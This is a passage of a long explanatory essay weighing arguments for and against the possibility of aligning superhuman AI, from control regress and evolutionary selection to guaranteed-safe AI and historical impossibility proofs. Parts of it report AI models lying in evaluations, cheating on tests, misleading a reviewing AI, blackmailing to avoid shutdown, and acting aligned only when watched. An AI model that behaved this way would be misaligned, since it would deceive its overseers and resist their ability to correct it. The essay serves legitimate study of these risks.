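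Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have two replies about probable predictions. First, they want a proof that the predictions fall within a stated margin of error. That is reasonable to ask for before anyone switches on a dangerous machine, but it brings back the guarantee claim. Second, they appeal to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. They take it to mean that anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system. The controller of a superhuman AI would then be about as complex as the AI and possibly as dangerous, so it would need its own controller, and so on.

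But as Yampolskiy quotes it, the theorem concerns regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. A regulator that is just good enough can work without representing most of the system it regulates, as when a thermostat keeps a house warm with no representation of the furniture.

The regress would also stop if the predictor were very capable but had no goals of its own. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered a "stupid but complex" predictor and found no reason to think that one could exist. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead proposes an intelligent predictor called Scientist AI. Its developers would train it to predict honestly what agents will do and what their actions will cause, in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences. Without preferences, it would have no motive to distort its predictions to change what happens. Scientist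 AI is still a proposal, and a superhuman version might have preferences, but the regress argument doesn't rule out this specific design.

### Selection over the long run

Remmelt Ellen, whose definitions of AGI and control came up earlier, makes a more unusual argument, which he learned from his mentor, the systems theorist Forrest Landry. They call the process it describes "substrate-needs convergence". The substrate is the physical material an AI runs on, and they argue that its needs eventually override the AI's goals.

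1. An AI that maintains itself without people is a large population of parts, which it keeps repairing, replacing and redesigning as it learns.
2. Some parts affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or get copied, and those parts become more common, whether or not anything intends this.
3. The conditions that suit such parts are deadly to people. Making chips takes extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and machines do well with little oxygen or water.
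4. A control system can detect and correct only a tiny share of the parts' effects, while selection acts on all of them.
5. So the machinery eventually makes the Earth unliveable for people, whatever goals it started with.

The argument doesn't assume that the AI wants to harm anyone. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of feathers, which spread among small dinosaurs although no dinosaur was trying to fly.

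In an online exchange, a commenter asked why the machines couldn't go and live elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen replied that some would stay behind, and that expecting them all to leave was like expecting an invasive species to leave Australia by agreement. The commenter said that whole societies can restrain themselves for generations, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short by evolutionary standards, and that cows and people need much the same environment. He also thinks that nearly all of the machine population would have to show restraint, because a few exceptions could kill everyone.

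Premise 4 is the weakest. No controller could track every effect of every part, but it might not need to. People need breathable air, bearable temperatures and safe food. A controller could measure these directly and shut down whatever was changing them, even if it didn't know why the change had started. Our bodies face a similar problem, because selection favours cells that divide faster than their neighbours. Our bodies don't track every molecule, but they usually keep cancer in check for decades. Many people do eventually die of cancer, so the comparison doesn't show that control would last forever.

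How long control could last depends largely on whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose there are three, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and disaster follows only if all three fail in the same year. The chance of disaster is 1 in a billion per year if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if a single change in the machinery can disable all three. The commenter suggested that a superintelligence could use safeguards like these to stay stable for very long periods. Ellen thinks this works for aircraft software, where engineers know what has to be kept safe, but not for a machine that keeps learning to work in ways its original safeguards weren't designed for.

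Neither of them can settle this by logic. The commenter observed that we can easily imagine simple worlds in which the controller wins, so whether it would win in ours depends on the facts. Another reader thought Ellen had asserted, rather than proved, that selection would overwhelm any attempt at control. Ellen repeated in reply that selection has far more effects to work on than a controller does. This doesn't help, because those effects may all have to pass through a few points that the controller can guard, just as a burglar with a thousand ways to approach a house may still have to come through one of two doors.

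The argument also covers less than the construction claim, because it concerns only machinery that no longer needs people, over a period long enough for selection to change that machinery. By the lenient standard set earlier, one kind of safe superhuman system would be enough. That system could depend on people for power and spare parts, and they could retire it after thirty years. Ellen suspects that safe AGI is the perpetual motion machine of our time, but he means AGI that stays safe for as long as it exists. A forecaster whose standard requires that should give his argument more weight. The argument would apply no matter who built the machines, so it is one of the few that could support the existence claim.

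### No stable target

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann argues that the trouble starts with the goal.

1. To align an AI, developers have to specify what it should be aligned with.
2. People's values conflict and change over time, partly because of AI itself.
3. So there is no single, stable set of human values to specify.
4. So alignment with human values is not well defined, and nobody can solve it once and for all.

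Großmann gives several examples of how the target can move. An AI might help a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, which seems harmless until a new disease appears that relies on a similar process. Widespread use of AI agents might also make people more willing to let machines act on their own, so the AI would have helped change the standard people judge it by.

Conflicts between people's values are a problem even if nothing changes. Großmann cites a 2018 paper in which Eckersley showed that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. The argument uses impossibility results about collective choice, from the same family as Arrow's theorem. The Marquis de Condorcet described the simplest version of the difficulty in the eighteenth century. Suppose three residents tell an AI how they want it to spend their town's money.

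| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | School | Park |
| Ben | School | Park | Hospital |
| Cara | Park | Hospital | School |

Ana and Cara prefer the hospital to the school, Ana and Ben prefer the school to the park, and Ben and Cara prefer the park to the hospital. Whatever the AI chooses, two of the three residents would prefer something else. If "what the residents want" means a consistent ranking by majority vote, an AI can't be aligned with it, because no such ranking exists.

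But suppose the AI could also poison the reservoir. All three residents put this last, so the AI can rule it out without settling whether to build the hospital, the school or the park. Arrow's theorem allows this, since one of its fairness conditions is that if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must rank it higher too. The theorem creates difficulties when people disagree, and hardly anyone wants humanity to die out. People do disagree about smaller harms and about how much risk to accept, but a system can avoid killing everyone without waiting for them to agree.

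If alignment only requires avoiding a catastrophe, the weakest step is therefore the one from 3 to 4. Großmann anticipates this objection and answers that it assumes we can identify catastrophic risks in advance, whereas in a complicated society small changes can interact and pass thresholds that nobody foresaw. As an example, he cites research on software that predicts crime. When police patrol a district more heavily, they record more crime there, and the software then sends even more police.

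This is a good point about prediction, but it doesn't show that the target is undefined. We can agree that a billion deaths would be a catastrophe without knowing what might cause them. A superhuman system might also be better than we are at noticing when something is about to cause them.

Großmann also argues that alignment doesn't carry over from single systems to groups. In one study he cites, AI agents that each had a default position tended to conform to one another, and whole populations ended up with the opposite view. If a superhuman system consists of a million cooperating copies, developers have to make the whole group safe, and testing one copy won't be enough. That makes the work harder but is no reason to think it's impossible.

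His conclusions are milder than his title suggests. He accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. But he denies that anyone can guarantee alignment wherever people might use a system, and he adds that rare failures accumulate over millions of uses. These points support his claim about guarantees and show why a low failure rate is harder to achieve, but they don't show that a rate below 1% over a system's working life is impossible.

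### What the forecaster should change

No proof here would force someone who gave the construction claim 10% and the existence claim 2% to raise either figure, but she should still check that her figures allow for two possibilities. People may never find a way to learn a dangerous system's goals without running it, which would make the construction claim true even if safe designs exist. Selection may also eventually defeat every safeguard, which would make the existence claim true if a system has to stay safe indefinitely without people.

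If she had ignored the first possibility, she should raise her 10% a little. If she had ignored the second, how much she should change it depends on what she counts as a solution. The change should be small if she would accept a machine that people maintain and eventually retire, and larger if she wants one that can maintain itself forever.

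## Weighing the reasons to think a solution exists

People who think alignment has a solution have their own arguments, and these need the same checks as the arguments for impossibility.

### Counting every possible policy

One argument that a solution exists relies on little more than counting. A machine with finitely many possible inputs and outputs and a finite working life has finitely many possible policies, where a policy is a complete table of what the machine does after each possible history of inputs. If some sequence of outputs would lead to a good future, at least one of these policies produces it, so a machine that leads to a good future is possible, although the argument is no help in building one.

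Suppose a machine controls the gate of a town's dam for two days. Each morning a sensor reads "rain" or "dry", and the machine opens or shuts the gate. The town floods if the gate is shut on a rainy day and runs out of water if the gate is open on a dry one. The machine can face six histories of readings (two on the first morning and four on the second), so there are 2^6 = 64 policies. If the first day is rainy and the second is dry, the right sequence is "open, shut", and 16 of the 64 policies produce it.

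But only one of those 16 policies, opening the gate exactly when it rains, works in every weather. The argument as stated implies only that some policy will happen to suit the future we get, but a reliably safe system has to work in many possible futures. Its inputs must therefore contain enough information. If the sensor were stuck on "dry", no policy would work in every weather.

A policy can also exist as a mathematical object without anyone being able to build it. Over 30 days the table has about 2 billion entries, which would fit on a phone. Over 300 days it has about 4 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The dam can be run without the table, because the one-line rule "open when it rains" gives the same results. Most tables can't be reduced to a short rule, though, and nobody knows whether the good policies for a superhuman system can be.

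Critics of the argument also ask why the machine it describes should count as superhuman. One defender answered that anything that achieves the best possible outcome is a superintelligence, but this settles the question by definition. A better answer is to suppose that a thousand careful scientists could work on medicine for a century without causing a catastrophe. If a computer can reproduce human thinking, it could write whatever they would have written, and a fast enough one could do so in a week. That computer would be superhuman, at least in speed. It might still be less safe than the scientists, because the rest of the world would have a week to react instead of a century. Großmann's warning that a group may be less safe than its members also applies, since Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

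The most interesting objection is that superhuman systems might make every future worse simply by existing. For example, a superhuman system could run an advanced physics experiment that people might never be able to run, and the experiment might destroy everything around it even though all the careful estimates had indicated it was safe. In the dam example, all 64 policies would end in a flood if the town upstream emptied its reservoir as soon as anyone installed a gate machine.

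Defenders reply that a system better than people at everything would be better at holding back, and could do nothing. An idle system wouldn't meet the standard set earlier, which requires useful work, but a system could design vaccines and still leave dangerous physics alone. For the objection to succeed, every useful kind of superhuman system would have to cause a disaster, and nobody has given much reason to believe that.

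The counting argument is therefore weak evidence against the existence claim, mainly by making it hard to see how a safe superhuman system could be a contradiction in terms. The forecaster probably allowed for that already in the 2%. The argument has almost no bearing on the construction claim. The number of policies for the 30-day dam has about 646 million digits. With unlimited time we could search them all, but we would still have to recognise the right one, which we can do for the dam only because we know what the gate does.

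### Minds that care about weaker ones

People often look after beings far less capable than themselves, such as babies and cats. So greater capability doesn't always lead to harm, and any impossibility argument that implies it does must be wrong.

The example is weaker evidence of how reliable such care can be. People have also driven many species to extinction, usually without meaning to. Parents love their children partly because evolution favoured parents who did, and nothing similar would automatically make an AI care about us. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People usually cite this as a reason to worry, since it means that a very clever machine needn't be kind, but it also means that one could be, so anyone who accepts the thesis has a reason to doubt the existence claim.

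Today's AI systems resemble people more than researchers once expected. Systems like AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of simulated games against themselves, and it wasn't clear how to teach them human values. Language models learn from human writing instead. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, told the publication Transformer that such a model "understands human values fairly innately". Understanding values isn't the same as acting on them, but it removes one obstacle to alignment.

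The resemblance may not last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger writes that a language model can play many characters, or personas. While a model is weak, training favours personas based on fiction about AI, because the model plays those well. A more capable model may do better by acting on its own guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. If that persona were misaligned, it could also be much better at hiding its misalignment.

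Even an AI that cared about us might do things we couldn't evaluate. If ants had somehow made people serve their interests, a well-meaning person might move the colony into a heated tank with endless sugar, and nothing the ants had ever wanted would determine whether this was good for them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an AI to share all our values. It matters less if the goal is to avoid catastrophe, because wiping out the colony would clearly be bad for the ants.

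Built minds have some advantages over evolved ones. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that institutions can now delegate work only to people, whose goals often differ from the institution's. Developers can copy an AI, examine its internal workings and retrain it, none of which parents can do with a child. The human example makes the existence claim less likely, but whether people could build such a mind on purpose depends on how well these methods work.

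### A guarantee relative to a model

A mathematical guarantee would be much better evidence than an analogy. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods for producing one. Each has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
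- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. It might supply a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For the dam, the world model would describe how rain fills the reservoir, and the specification might require the chance of a flood to stay below one in a million a year. The verifier would check the controller against every rainfall pattern the model allows.

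Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this much assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, but engineers think there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, such as an earthquake. The real risk could then be as high as about 2%, which is too high by the standard set earlier, and a better proof wouldn't reduce it.

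Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and to err on the side of caution where possible. But caution can make a system less useful. A dam controller that treated every day as a possible storm would never shut the gate, and the town would run out of water. A superhuman system that could take only actions people fully understood might be safe but not much use. Writing the specification is also difficult. A rule against harming people requires formal definitions of "harm" and "cause", and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise in general, though theoretical proposals exist. Verification also requires the computing power described earlier, although developers could reduce the amount needed by choosing designs that are safe by construction.

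For superhuman systems, this is still a proposal in 2026. Dalrymple has become much more optimistic, but mostly for other reasons. His lowered estimate of extinction risk assumes no further progress on alignment, so it doesn't depend on the programme succeeding. Transformer reports that he hopes weaker, aligned models can be used to monitor stronger ones, particularly because current models are more aligned than he expected.

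A guarantee for one useful superhuman system would refute both the guarantee claim and the construction claim, provided that people had good grounds to trust its world model. The proposal offers a possible route to a solution, which is a reason not to go much above 10%. It isn't much of a reason to go lower, because the hardest step is modeling a world that contains a system with options nobody has thought of.

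### Why some researchers expect a solution

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike bases his optimism mainly on what happened in 2025. Early that year, models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on programming tests and lying in evaluations, and he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. By the end of the year, the newest models behaved far better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to get the model to misbehave and another judges the result. Simple fixes worked well. Agentic misalignment (harmful behaviour by a model acting on its own, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down) fell to essentially zero after Anthropic added some training examples aimed at it.

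Leike's plan is to align an AI that can take over alignment research. He argues that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher can too. This is reasonable, but humans can work it out only if the construction claim is false. If the claim is true, even a million automated researchers will fail, though sooner than a million people would.

Many researchers hope to proceed in steps, with each aligned model helping to align a slightly more capable successor. Each step would have to be very reliable, because even with a 99% chance of success at each one, the chance of completing 20 is only about 82%. To keep the total risk below 1%, each step could fail at most about once in 2,000 times. These figures assume that nobody catches and repairs a failure, which people might do while they still understand the models' work. But a reader of Leike's essay objected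 that closely related models would make the same mistakes, so they couldn't correct one another the way independent scientists do.

Hubinger is more pessimistic about the practical difficulty, but his argument bears most directly on the construction claim. He argues that overseeing a system by its behaviour should get harder as the system becomes more capable, because it gets better at acting aligned when watched. He sees no similar reason why reading its internal workings must get harder. A more capable model isn't clearly better at pretending without thinking about the pretence. If he is right, people might be able to recognise a dangerous system without running it, and whether they could was one of the forecaster's two main worries. He could be wrong, since a superhuman system might think in concepts that people can't follow.

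He also gives probabilities for several ways alignment could go wrong. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from misalignment that arises just from training larger models to predict text, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. His largest figure was 20–25%, for training that rewards AI systems for success on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Gathering resources and power helps with almost any such task. He doesn't think developers have done enough of this training yet to find out whether he is right.

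Others think the problem is solvable but doubt the world will solve it in time. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes safe AI is possible but says companies won't produce it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, writes that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will and investment. They disagree with Garriga-Alonso about the deadline claim, but all three reject or nearly reject the construction claim.

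### Results on present models

AI systems have begun to do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. They then shared the results and tried again, for up to two days.

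A method's score was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed. For example, a method that raised a model from 60% to 90% on a test closed three quarters of the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero overall if any one of those results didn't improve.

The agents succeeded with all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. Their leading methods also improved the models' scores on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Proposals from 28 human safety researchers did worse than the agents' methods on all seven failures they covered. However, the agents had an advantage because they could learn from about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise the ideas they submitted.

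In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These results are impressive, but they concern failures that people already knew how to measure. The paper limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, though the blog version has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. When the agents optimised for a single test, their gains didn't carry over to others, so even a known failure needed several good tests. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

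Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in 8 it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts. Anthropic has also caught Claude taking test answers from a remote computer and picking out its best results. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating in Chen and colleagues' study because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

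We would expect misbehaviour like this from an immature technology whether or not alignment has a solution. Early aircraft crashed often even though safe flight was possible.

### Why this evidence bears mostly on the deadline

The table below groups the forecaster's 100 cases by outcome and shows how little she can learn about the construction claim from either kind of evidence. Suppose she thinks the August results had an 80% chance of happening if people will succeed in time and a 60% chance if they won't. She puts the chance of the misbehaviour at 60% if they will succeed and 90% if they won't. These numbers, like her others, are invented.

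| Outcome | Before | After the August results | After the misbehaviour too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solvable by people | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Solvable, but too late | 40% | 34% | 42% |
| Solved in time | 50% | 57% | 47% |

The deadline claim is true in the first two rows, so its probability is their sum, which falls from 50% to 43% and then rises to 53%. The construction claim stays within about 1.5 points of 10%. "Too late" remains four times as likely as "never" because she would expect the same behaviour from today's models in both cases. The construction claim is about systems whose work people can't check, but people can still read what today's models write.

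The speed of alignment progress matters for the deadline but not for the construction claim. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes. If the failure rate halved every year while the number of uses quadrupled, the number of failures would still double. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability once the remaining failures appear only on tasks that take days, because each experiment will take much longer.

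Experiments in which a weak overseer trains a stronger system could better distinguish "too late" from "never", because people will be the weak overseers of superhuman systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes work of this kind. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Both models were still weak enough for people to check. The forecaster should lower her 10% if such methods keep working as the gap between overseer and system widens, and raise it if they always fail at about the same gap, whatever anyone tries.

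## Comparing with past impossibility results

Ellen compares safe AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and Landry calls aligned AGI a "perpetual general benefit machine". If they are right, funding alignment research is like funding a perpetual motion machine. But people have declared many other goals impossible. In some of those cases, people got what they wanted by another route, and in others the proof relied on a premise that nobody had to accept.

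### Goals that stayed out of reach

In the early eighteenth century, scholars still disagreed about perpetual motion. Descartes had claimed that nature conserves "quantity of motion", roughly weight times speed. Leibniz objected that this would make perpetual motion possible, which he thought absurd. Suppose a 4 kg ball falls one metre and passes all its quantity of motion to a 1 kg ball. The small ball would move four times as fast as the big one had. Height grows with the square of speed, so the small ball could rise 16 metres. By falling from there, it could lift the big ball four metres, to three metres above where the big ball started.

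Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, accepted Descartes's rule in the 1710s and drew the opposite conclusion, that gravity could power a perpetual motion machine. According to *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (2013), he later decided that the conserved quantity depends on the square of the speed. Under that rule, the small ball rises only four metres and there is no net gain, so he withdrew his argument in 1722. By then he was in a public controversy over whether Orffyreus had discovered perpetual motion.

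In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining perpetual motion machines, though it had no proof that they were impossible. BBVA OpenMind's *The Perpetual Motion Machine* attributes the decision to repeated failures. The laws of thermodynamics came in the second half of the nineteenth century. The first law is that the energy of an isolated system stays constant. The second is that its entropy, a measure of how evenly energy has spread out, never falls, so no engine can power a ship just by cooling the sea. Max Planck, quoted in *Realization of Maxwell's Hypothesis*, deduced the second law from the impossibility of such an engine, and pointed out that anyone who found an exception to the law could use it to build one.

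These laws now let engineers reject a design without inspecting it. When Charles Redheffer exhibited a perpetual generator in America in 1812, Robert Fulton exposed him only after finding a hidden cord that led to an old man turning a crank upstairs. Rather than attempt perpetual motion, engineers now build machines that take energy from outside, such as clocks wound by changes in air pressure.

The Academy's refusal also covered squaring the circle, which means drawing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only an unmarked ruler and a compass. If the circle's radius is 1, the square's sides must have length √π. *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005) describes the memoir that ended the Academy's patience. Its author, La Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, claimed that π was 256/81, or about 3.16, and took the square root of a number to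 be an eighth of it. The Academy had received more than 300 memoirs on the subject since 1686. It had already remarked in 1701 that geometers would long ago have declared the problem impossible if they had been willing to settle for strong likelihood.

The proof took another century. Pierre Wantzel showed in 1837 that a ruler and compass can produce only lengths that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, such as x² − 2 = 0. In 1882 Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation. This means √π doesn't either, so a ruler and compass can't produce a square with sides of that length.

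So the Academy was right about both problems long before anyone could prove it. This supports treating a long run of failures as evidence that a problem has no solution. But the 300 memoirs are weaker evidence than they might seem, because someone who thinks √x is x/8 would fail at solvable problems too. The failures of good mathematicians over two thousand years were much better evidence. Alignment researchers have been trying for a few decades, and nobody has yet built the systems they most want to align.

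Lindemann's proof also depends on which tools people may use. If we roll a wheel half a turn along the ground, it travels exactly π times its radius, and we can then use a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as the wheel. Surveyors never needed an exact answer. The approximation 355/113 for π was already in use before the Academy existed. For a circular field a kilometre across, it gives an area that is wrong by about the size of a sheet of A4 paper.

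### Goals people reached another way

Despite Turing's and Rice's theorems, people have proved a great deal about the programs they care about. *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible* (2009) points out that a program must halt if each of its loops runs a fixed number of times, and that most real programs are easy to check for similar reasons. It also describes TERMINATOR, a Microsoft project that has had good success finding out whether programs can hang.

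Some programmers write software with the proof in mind from the start. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as specified. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took around 20 person-years. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did something similar for CompCert, a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. When researchers at the University of Utah tested compilers with random programs, they found errors in every other compiler they tried. The few errors they found in CompCert were all in parts that the proof didn't cover.

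These proofs assume that the hardware works and that the specification describes what people want. An operating system's core has few jobs, so its developers could write a specification for it, but nobody can yet write one for avoiding catastrophe.

Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every computer virus without ever raising a false alarm. As in Turing's proof, the obstacle is a program that does the opposite of whatever the detector predicts. Companies responded with scanners that make some mistakes, phones that run only approved software, and backups. These defences work well enough for people to keep using computers, although the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 of them in 2017. Owners with backups could restore their files, a remedy that would have no equivalent if misaligned AI destroyed civilisation.

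The next example leaves much less risk. An airline keeps its bookings on several computers, which have to agree on who bought the last seat. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson considered a network in which messages can take any length of time and one computer may crash. They proved that, without random choices, no method can guarantee that the working computers will reach agreement, because they can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one.

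One solution is to let the computers toss coins when they are deadlocked, as Michael Ben-Or proposed in 1983. If each round has at least an even chance of producing agreement, the chance that they are still undecided after 30 rounds is less than one in a billion. Engineers can also assume that messages will eventually start arriving within some time limit. The computers may then stall while the network is unreliable, but they never sell the same seat twice.

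### Premises that proved too narrow

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to prove that nobody could complete the theory with hidden variables, meaning extra facts about a particle that settle every result in advance. He assumed that these predetermined results would add in the same way as the averages of many measurements.

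That assumption fails in a simple case. In suitable units, a particle's spin in any direction always comes out as +1 or −1. If x and y are the spins in two perpendicular directions, the average spin along the diagonal between them is the average of (x + y)/√2. But if x and y are each +1 or −1, (x + y)/√2 is √2, 0 or −√2, none of which is a possible result. So no hidden values could satisfy von Neumann's assumption, whether or not hidden variables exist.

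*No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti, 2021) describes how long it took physicists to notice the flaw in von Neumann's proof against hidden-variable theories. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had assumed something equivalent to his conclusion. Two physicists who hadn't heard of her objection still called the proof decisive in 1963, although David Bohm had published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952. John Bell explained the flaw in 1966 and later called the proof "silly". In 2010, Jeff Bub replied that Bell had misread von Neumann and that the proof had established something important.

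*Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) mentions that Bell criticised the earlier proofs against hidden variables in the same paper that contained his own theorem. His theorem rules out hidden-variable theories in which nothing can affect distant particles instantly. Bohm's theory survives because it allows such effects. A bad impossibility proof can therefore be followed by a good one with a narrower conclusion, and somebody who refutes an impossibility argument about AI should expect a better one to follow.

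Another case comes from particle physics, where a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. Some symmetries involve space and time, such as moving an experiment to another town. Others are internal, such as swapping protons with neutrons, which makes almost no difference to the strong force between them. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the two kinds into one larger symmetry, partly to explain why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses. William McGlinn proved in 1964 that this couldn't be done under certain assumptions, and Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh relaxed some of them in 1965. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula removed other restrictions in 1967, though they added physical assumptions of their own, and nearly everyone then gave up trying to combine the two kinds.

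All three proofs assumed that symmetries form a Lie algebra. In a Lie algebra, the rules concern AB − BA, the difference between doing two operations in one order and in the other. A more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which mathematicians had described in the 1950s, also has rules about the sum AB + BA. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups of physicists used it without realising, and each found a way, now called supersymmetry, to combine the two kinds of symmetry. According to Dardashti, none of them had set out to do this and none of their papers cited Coleman and Mandula. Experiments have not yet shown that supersymmetry exists in nature, but the theorem was thought to rule it out even in theory.

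Cryptographers had a similar experience with obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can learn its secrets by reading it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues studied an ideal version, in which someone who has the scrambled code can learn nothing more than someone who can only run it. They built programs that can't be obfuscated in this sense. Roughly, such a program outputs a secret when its input is a program that behaves as it does. Anyone with the scrambled code can get the secret by running the program on its own code, but someone who can only run it has no such program to use as input.

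The same paper suggested a weaker goal. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell their scrambled versions apart. Researchers proposed the first plausible method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai found one that relies on well-studied assumptions. Scrambling that meets this goal is enough for many cryptographic tasks, although the methods are still far too slow for everyday use. A well-founded way round the theorem took nearly twenty years to find, which would have been too late if people had needed one within ten.

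### What separates these cases

Dardashti treats a no-go theorem as a contradiction between a goal and, among other things, the physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them and the theory in which the proof takes place. People usually resolve the contradiction by giving up the goal or one of the physical assumptions. Dardashti thinks they pay too little attention to the mathematics, because observation can rarely show that only one mathematical representation is possible. So he recommends treating a new no-go theorem as a list of things to try changing, and concluding that the goal is impossible only if the changes fail.

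He also points out that ruling out one goal doesn't rule out a weaker one. For example, Bell's theorem excludes a certain kind of theory about nature, but an ordinary computer can still reproduce many of the same measurement statistics. *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* argues that Bell's result becomes a no-go theorem only when someone adds conditions on which explanations count.

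We can predict how a case will end mostly from how well supported its premises are and whether something close to the goal would be good enough.

| Goal | What the proof relies on | Would something close do? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion | Physical laws | No | Nobody achieved it |
| Squaring the circle | A rule about tools | Only for practical uses | The exact version stayed impossible |
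| Deciding what programs do | A formal model | Yes, for chosen programs | People verified programs such as seL4 |
| Perfect virus detection | A formal model | Mostly | People live with some infections |
| Guaranteed agreement between computers | A formal model | Yes | Chance or time limits solve it |
| Hidden variables | An unjustified assumption | Depends on whether the theory must be local | Bohm's theory, which isn't local |
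| Combined symmetries | A choice of mathematics | Not needed | Supersymmetry |
| Ideal obfuscation | A strict definition | Yes, for many uses | A weaker form, slowly |

Laws that have survived every test so far rule out perpetual motion, and getting close to it doesn't help. A wheel that keeps 99.9% of its energy on each turn loses half of it after about 693 turns and never produces a surplus. By contrast, computers that reach agreement with a probability of 99.9999999% are nearly as useful as ones that always do.

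A theorem about a formal model can still end the search if people insist on exactly what it rules out, as the circle-squarers did. A physical law can't establish for certain that a goal is impossible. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, argues that nobody can ever establish what is ultimately possible in physics. But people don't need certainty to refuse to invest in perpetual motion. This comparison also covers only eight cases, and it's easy to find features that fit so few cases after seeing how they ended.

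### Where the alignment arguments belong

The arguments from the halting problem and computing cost resemble the theorems about programs, viruses and agreement because they too concern formal models and worst cases. The arguments of Yampolskiy and of Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also resemble these theorems to the extent that they rule out only certainty.

Whether "close" is good enough for alignment depends on the failure rate. A virus scanner that misses one new virus in a thousand is still worth having, but a superhuman system that causes a catastrophe once in a thousand uses is not. The standard of less than a 1% chance of failure over a system's working life is therefore closer to the reliability engineers achieved in getting computers to agree than in detecting viruses. They got computers to agree reliably by repeating a simple step whose odds they understood, and nobody knows of a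 similar step for alignment.

Rudnick's argument is closer to von Neumann's. Its premise that only an equal can limit a superintelligence is nearly the same as its conclusion that people can't, so Hermann's complaint applies. Brcic and Yampolskiy's table includes another example from AI, listing the no free lunch theorems beside later proofs that free lunches exist in some settings, such as problems with continuous ranges of options.

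Coleman and Mandula's case shows that counting the arguments for an impossibility can mislead. Three proofs looked much stronger than one, but all three shared an assumption that turned out to be unnecessary. Several of the arguments about AI likewise share a demand for certainty, and dropping it weakens all of them at once. Optimists can make the same mistake, since several reassuring experiments on current models would all be misleading if superhuman systems behave differently.

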